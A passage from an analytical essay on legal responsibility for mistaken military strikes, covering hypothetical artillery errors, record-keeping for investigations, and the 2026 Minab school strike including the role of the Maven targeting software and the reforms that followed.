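There are good objections to Crootof's proposal. A rich army might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, and an army fighting for its country's survival may not care about the cost. States that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for every weapon. Payment also cannot replace a finding that somebody did wrong, which some families want more than money. But states have sometimes paid without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, while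 denying legal liability. Crootof's proposal would make such payments mandatory.

### Three mistakes at the farmhouse

Suppose the strike destroys the truck, kills its driver and leaves the house standing. The truck belonged to the dairy. How far anyone is responsible depends on how the mistake happened.

In the honest version, the crew makes two passes, but a tarpaulin hides the milk tank from both sides. Another unit reports military radio traffic from the same trees. The officer knows a family is in the house and so orders one guided shell instead of six ordinary ones.

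In the careless version, the milk tank is plainly visible in the drone's picture. Nobody is under fire, and the drone has twenty minutes of battery left. Within five seconds of seeing the words "enemy truck", the officer approves firing six shells without opening the picture.

In the policy version, the brigade commander gives one officer 120 proposed targets an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. The screen shows only labels, and the commander reprimands officers who fall behind. Staff have already reported that about one in five approved targets is a civilian vehicle.

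The table applies the rules described above. A court could disagree, especially about the policy version, for which there is no close precedent.

| Who might answer | Honest mistake | Careless approval | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver, for a war crime | No | Unlikely, unless the approver suspected the truck was civilian | Unlikely |
| Approver, under military discipline | No | Yes | Perhaps, for not objecting |
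| Commander | No | Perhaps, for poor training or supervision | Yes, and possibly for a war crime |
| State, for breaking the law | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | No | Only if it hid a known fault | Only if it hid a known fault |
| State, under Crootof's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The careless approval shows that the law of attack covers more conduct than criminal law does. The officer broke Article 57 by skipping a check that would have taken a few seconds, so the state owes compensation. But a war-crimes charge will probably fail unless a prosecutor can show that the officer suspected the truth. The officer could cite the speed of the approval as evidence that they had no doubts.

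In the policy version, the approver can say that nothing more was feasible in 30 seconds with only a label to look at. The army should not be able to use this excuse, because it created those conditions. More was feasible for the brigade commander, who could have added a second reviewer, shown the approver the pictures or accepted fewer strikes. Since Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, responsibility falls most naturally on the commander. The approver could still have refused, but this is a weaker basis for blame if refusing brought punishment.

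The commander's state of mind is the hardest issue. The commander knew that any one truck had a one-in-five chance of being civilian, which is far from knowing that the strike would hit a civilian vehicle. But if the officer approves 45 such targets in a day, the chance that none is civilian is 0.8⁴⁵, or about 1 in 23,000. The commander could therefore be practically certain that strikes under the policy would hit civilian vehicles in the ordinary course of events, without knowing which ones.

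A prosecutor would argue that this satisfies the Rome Statute's definition of intent, or that the commander launched an indiscriminate attack knowing it would cause excessive civilian harm, which is a grave breach of the Protocol. The defence would answer that each strike was a separate attack on something the approver believed to be military. The advocacy group Article 36 has warned that armies might define an "attack" broadly to make fewer legal judgements. Here the broad definition would help the prosecution, because it is much clearer what the commander knew about the whole day's strikes than about any single truck.

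## Investigating a strike after the fact

To convict the brigade commander who allowed 30 seconds per target, a prosecutor would have to prove what the staff had told the commander and how officers approved attacks that day. Craters and wreckage can't show either, but the army's digital records might, if the army kept them and let the prosecutor see them.

### The records an investigator needs

An investigator needs the data as they stood at approval. Suppose an investigator examines the farmhouse strike two months later, after somebody has corrected the map to mark the house as inhabited. If the system stores only the latest version of each entry, the investigator will see a warning that the approver never had, and may blame the wrong person.

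| Record | What it could settle | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Video as the approver saw it | Whether the milk tank was visible on that screen | Delta keeps imagery with each published target; published accounts mention no recording of the approver's screen |
| The cue, its score and the threshold | Whether the software or a person first called the truck military | Not described for Avengers or Shrike |
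| Software version and settings | Whether developers already knew of the fault | Not described for Avengers or Shrike |
| Source and age of each map entry | Whether "abandoned" was two days old or two months | Delta keeps the time and source of a sighting |
| Who labelled, who approved, and when | Whether anyone had time to look | Delta keeps the handle of the user who reported a target |
| Rejected cues and missions | Whether the approver ever refused | The US Army plans to train software on soldiers' responses, which implies storing some of them |

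A drone may store sharper video than it can send over a weak radio link. An investigator who watches the stored video could conclude that the person who approved the strike ignored a milk tank, when it was only a grey smear on that person's screen.

Hindsight can mislead an investigator. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force's inspector general reviewed the video and found a child in view about two minutes before launch. He thought the child was easy to miss for anyone who was not looking for one. A fair test would show the recording, at its original quality and speed, to several crews who do not know what happened. If nine crews in ten notice the child, the original crew was probably careless, but if only one does, it made a mistake that most others would have made.

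Investigators also need records of the missions an officer refused. An officer who approved 45 missions and refused 75 was evidently choosing between them, but one who refused none may have approved missions without assessing them, or a good reviewer may have already stopped the bad ones. A five-second approval is weak evidence of carelessness if the officer had already watched the drone's video for ten minutes.

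Soldiers can open the images stored in Delta, but a court or a UN mission usually depends on the army that carried out the strike to hand over such material. A duty to keep records, like the one in the US Senate's draft clauses, does not by itself give outsiders a right to see those records.

### Few cases about artillery

Very few public cases reconstruct the decision behind a drone-directed artillery strike. The closest cases involve artillery without a known drone observer, or drones that carried out the attack themselves.

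| Strike | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian artillery fires into Ukraine's Kharkiv region, 2022 | Two captured soldiers admitted taking part | A Ukrainian court sentenced each to eleven and a half years |
| Russian drones attack civilians in Kherson, from July 2024 | Drone videos, many from Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with residents | A UN commission found war crimes and crimes against humanity |
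| Israeli shells hit homes in Beit Hanoun, Gaza, killing 19 civilians, 2006 | An internal inquiry that blamed a fault in an artillery radar | Israel's military prosecutors brought no charges |
| An Israeli drone hits an aid convoy in Gaza, killing seven people, 2024 | Drone video and an internal inquiry | The army dismissed two officers, including a brigade's fire support commander |

The two soldiers convicted in Ukraine, Alexander Bobikin and Alexander Ivanov, were a driver and a gunner. They pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to establish who had chosen the target or what that person knew. Gun crews know least about the target but are the people an enemy is likely to capture, so trials that depend on prisoners will tend to miss the people who chose the target.

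The Kherson findings rest on much better evidence of what the attackers knew. The UN commission, which can't try anyone, reasoned that drone operators who followed people by live video could see that they were attacking civilians. A drone that directs artillery could produce the same kind of evidence about its crew, but the video would not show what the crew told the battery. Units also choose which videos to publish, so the videos are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

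In the Beit Hanoun case, a UN mission led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu concluded in 2008 that the shelling might have been a war crime. It could not reach a firmer conclusion because only the Israeli military had the relevant facts. If the radar fault was the cause, the radar's records might have shown outsiders that the gunners were not to blame, so secrecy can also hurt soldiers who did nothing wrong.

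### How a school became a target

The best-documented recent failure of a targeting chain that used AI is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It was a cruise-missile strike on a pre-planned target, not an artillery mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

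American intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. At least one American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility seven years later.

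In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. After talks with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, The New Indian Express reports, citing Bloomberg. Preparing a list of proposed targets had once taken hours, but Maven did much of the work in minutes. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

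According to The New Indian Express, the people who then reviewed the target included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its classification as a military site stayed high throughout. Having many reviewers gave less protection than it seemed to, because a lawyer who starts from a wrong classification can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on a school.

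Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, also had a team for preventing civilian harm. Such teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced this team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory. Because the school had its own website, someone whose job was to look for civilians would have had a fair chance of catching the error, though they might still have missed it.

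Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media gave 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two lower counts. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Her caution was reasonable at the time, but the later counts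 differ by about a dozen deaths and leave little doubt about the scale.

### Maven's part in the mistake

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often expect such tools to do more than the contracts require.

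In March, former military officials and others had told Albergotti that people were to blame, not AI. They described a "deliberate" target, probably from a list that Central Command had built over decades. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had requested one. In this account, analysts either missed the school or failed to add it to the database. Later reporting makes the second explanation more likely, because one analyst saw the changes but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

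Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be right. Software can work as its contract requires and still lead users to trust data they shouldn't, for example by displaying a ten-year-old classification the same way as one from last week. Nothing published shows how Maven displayed the age of the school's record or what the reviewers saw on their screens. Outsiders can conclude that bad data caused the error, but without this information they can't tell how much the software made it harder to catch. The published evidence also does not show that AI independently decided to attack a school.

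### The war-crime finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in a strike on a school. The mission concluded that the school was the intended target and had not been hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also called on both countries to compensate victims fully.

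According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that the failure went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also found that American forces had not adequately verified the intelligence they relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site.

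This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that reviewers were highly confident the building was military, because someone who is sincerely confident is not aware of a substantial risk. The mission may be right about the United States as a whole, since an American analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person recognised the risk before the strike. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The target file and its review history could show who knew what, and whether the reported commander or the old classification was the main reason for the attack. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

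The White House responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department dismissed the findings, citing what it called the Human Rights Council's anti-American bias. In the statements Gulf News reports, neither the White House nor the State Department disputed the evidence about the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called for a war-crimes investigation in early March, and Amnesty International argued that American authorities could and should have known that the building was a school.

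Hegseth announced the Pentagon's own inquiry in March, under a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July CNN reported delays to a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September officials said the main inquiry had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it in late November.

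Another inquiry from the same war shows that an investigation can be partly released. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The US Army gave their families a report of nearly 400 pages, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Minab families have no comparable document. The Army's report is heavily redacted, with more than 50 pages blank, but it includes sworn statements from soldiers, so readers can see that some of them conflict with its conclusions.

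Iran has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and cites Iran's state-run Press TV, so the details need confirmation. The case in the United States could fail under the same combat exception that defeated the Flight 655 claims, and European courts usually give foreign states immunity for their armed forces' actions in war. Iran is also considering going to the International Criminal Court, but neither country is a member, so Iran would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction.

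### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

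A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot judge how well the checks work without knowing how many errors they missed and how many false warnings they raised. Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence database, so if an analyst removes a school from one day's target list after a warning, the old classification can return in the next plan unless someone also corrects the database.

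Software could run a simpler check without AI by blocking any fixed target whose classification nobody had reviewed within, say, a year. Blocked targets would have to wait for an analyst. If 300 of 1,000 targets had old records and each took an hour to review, ten analysts would need 30 hours each. Commanders would have to start earlier or attack fewer targets on the first day.

### What carries over to artillery

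The stale entry is the closest parallel to Minab, because here too a record was out of date, and as a result the battery commander did not know about the family in the farmhouse. If a neighbouring unit had seen washing on the line and reported it in a chat that did not feed the map, the Minab failure would have been repeated on a smaller scale. Several people could pass on the reviewer's unsupported "enemy truck" label in the same way. Both errors would be harder to catch in a hurry, because people who have only seconds tend to check whether the form is complete, not whether it is true.

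Other parts of the Minab case do not apply to artillery. Planners had days to check a building that had looked like a school for years, while a battery may have minutes to decide about a truck that arrived an hour ago. But the battery usually has a drone crew watching the target live, which the planners may have lacked. A crew watching the Minab school could have seen children in the yard, whatever the database contained. Artillery units should therefore put more effort into a last look at the target before firing, while planners of strikes on buildings should put more into keeping records current.

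Artillery strikes are also harder for outsiders to investigate. A Tomahawk normally lands very close to its aim point, so the damage helps show what the attacker meant to hit. Craters from ordinary shells are much weaker evidence of the intended target, as in *Gotovina*. According to Shalev, only the United States fires Tomahawks in the Iran war, but Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed guns, so fragments alone may not identify which side fired. The death of one dairy driver will seldom bring in a UN mission or a team of reporters, so the army's records are usually the main evidence.

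### Better records and their costs

An army could save a copy of the approver's screen at every decision, along with the last few minutes of video, the cue, the software version and the age of each entry. It could also require anyone who changes a label or overrides a warning to give a short reason.

Storing two minutes of video for each approval would be cheap. At two megabits per second, each clip would take up 30 megabytes, so a thousand approvals a day would need 30 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Keeping all the video would cost more but still be manageable. If each of the 100,000 drone streams that Avengers processes in a month lasted half an hour, they would fill about 45 terabytes. Collecting records at the front would be harder, because radio links are weak and crews are tired. The computer at the command post would have to save most of the record automatically and send it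 on later, since crews make many of these decisions in less time than it would take to fill in a two-minute form.

Armies have good security reasons to restrict access to strike records. The records could reveal where drones fly, what their cameras can see, which threshold the software uses and who operates it. An enemy who captured the records could learn how to hide from the software or build a better decoy. These are good reasons to encrypt the files, remove them quickly from forward positions and delay disclosure, but much weaker reasons to keep no records or to withhold them from an investigator with a security clearance.

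Outsiders also need some assurance that nobody has edited the records. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from each record, and changing even one frame of a video changes its hash. The army could give the hash to an independent body on the day of the strike and keep the video secret. If a court obtained the video years later, it could compute the hash again and compare the two. This would expose tampering but not an unrecorded strike, so the army would also need to number its fire missions in order, which would make a missing record visible.

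Some soldiers will object that constant recording invites people far from danger to second-guess them. It could also lead officers to write with later reviewers in mind, adding routine phrases such as "no civilians observed" to every approval. An army can reduce both problems by using most records for training and reserving disciplinary inquiries for cases of serious harm or signs of recklessness. The records would also protect an officer who made a careful decision that turned out badly.

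Civilian-harm tracking starts with the people hurt rather than the decision to strike. A tracking team collects reports from soldiers, hospitals, families and monitoring groups, matches them to strikes and looks for patterns. It can find errors the approver never learned about, since a battery that destroys a truck may record a success and move on. The Biden administration built up this work after the Kabul strike, and Hegseth's cuts reduced the Pentagon's teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people.

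Such teams are small compared with the number of strikes. If checking one target for civilian risk took an hour, ten people working twelve-hour days would need more than eight days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 83. Even Central Command's old team could not have checked every first-day target in the time available. It could have started with targets near homes, schools and clinics, and those with the oldest records. The Minab school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base and had its own street entrance, so it would have ranked near the top by either criterion.

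Teams that track civilian harm should record whether software proposed, labelled or ranked the target. This would let researchers compare civilian harm from strikes with and without the software's involvement, which they could not do for Maven in Somalia. An army that feared helping an enemy could make the comparison privately and publish only the rates of civilian harm.
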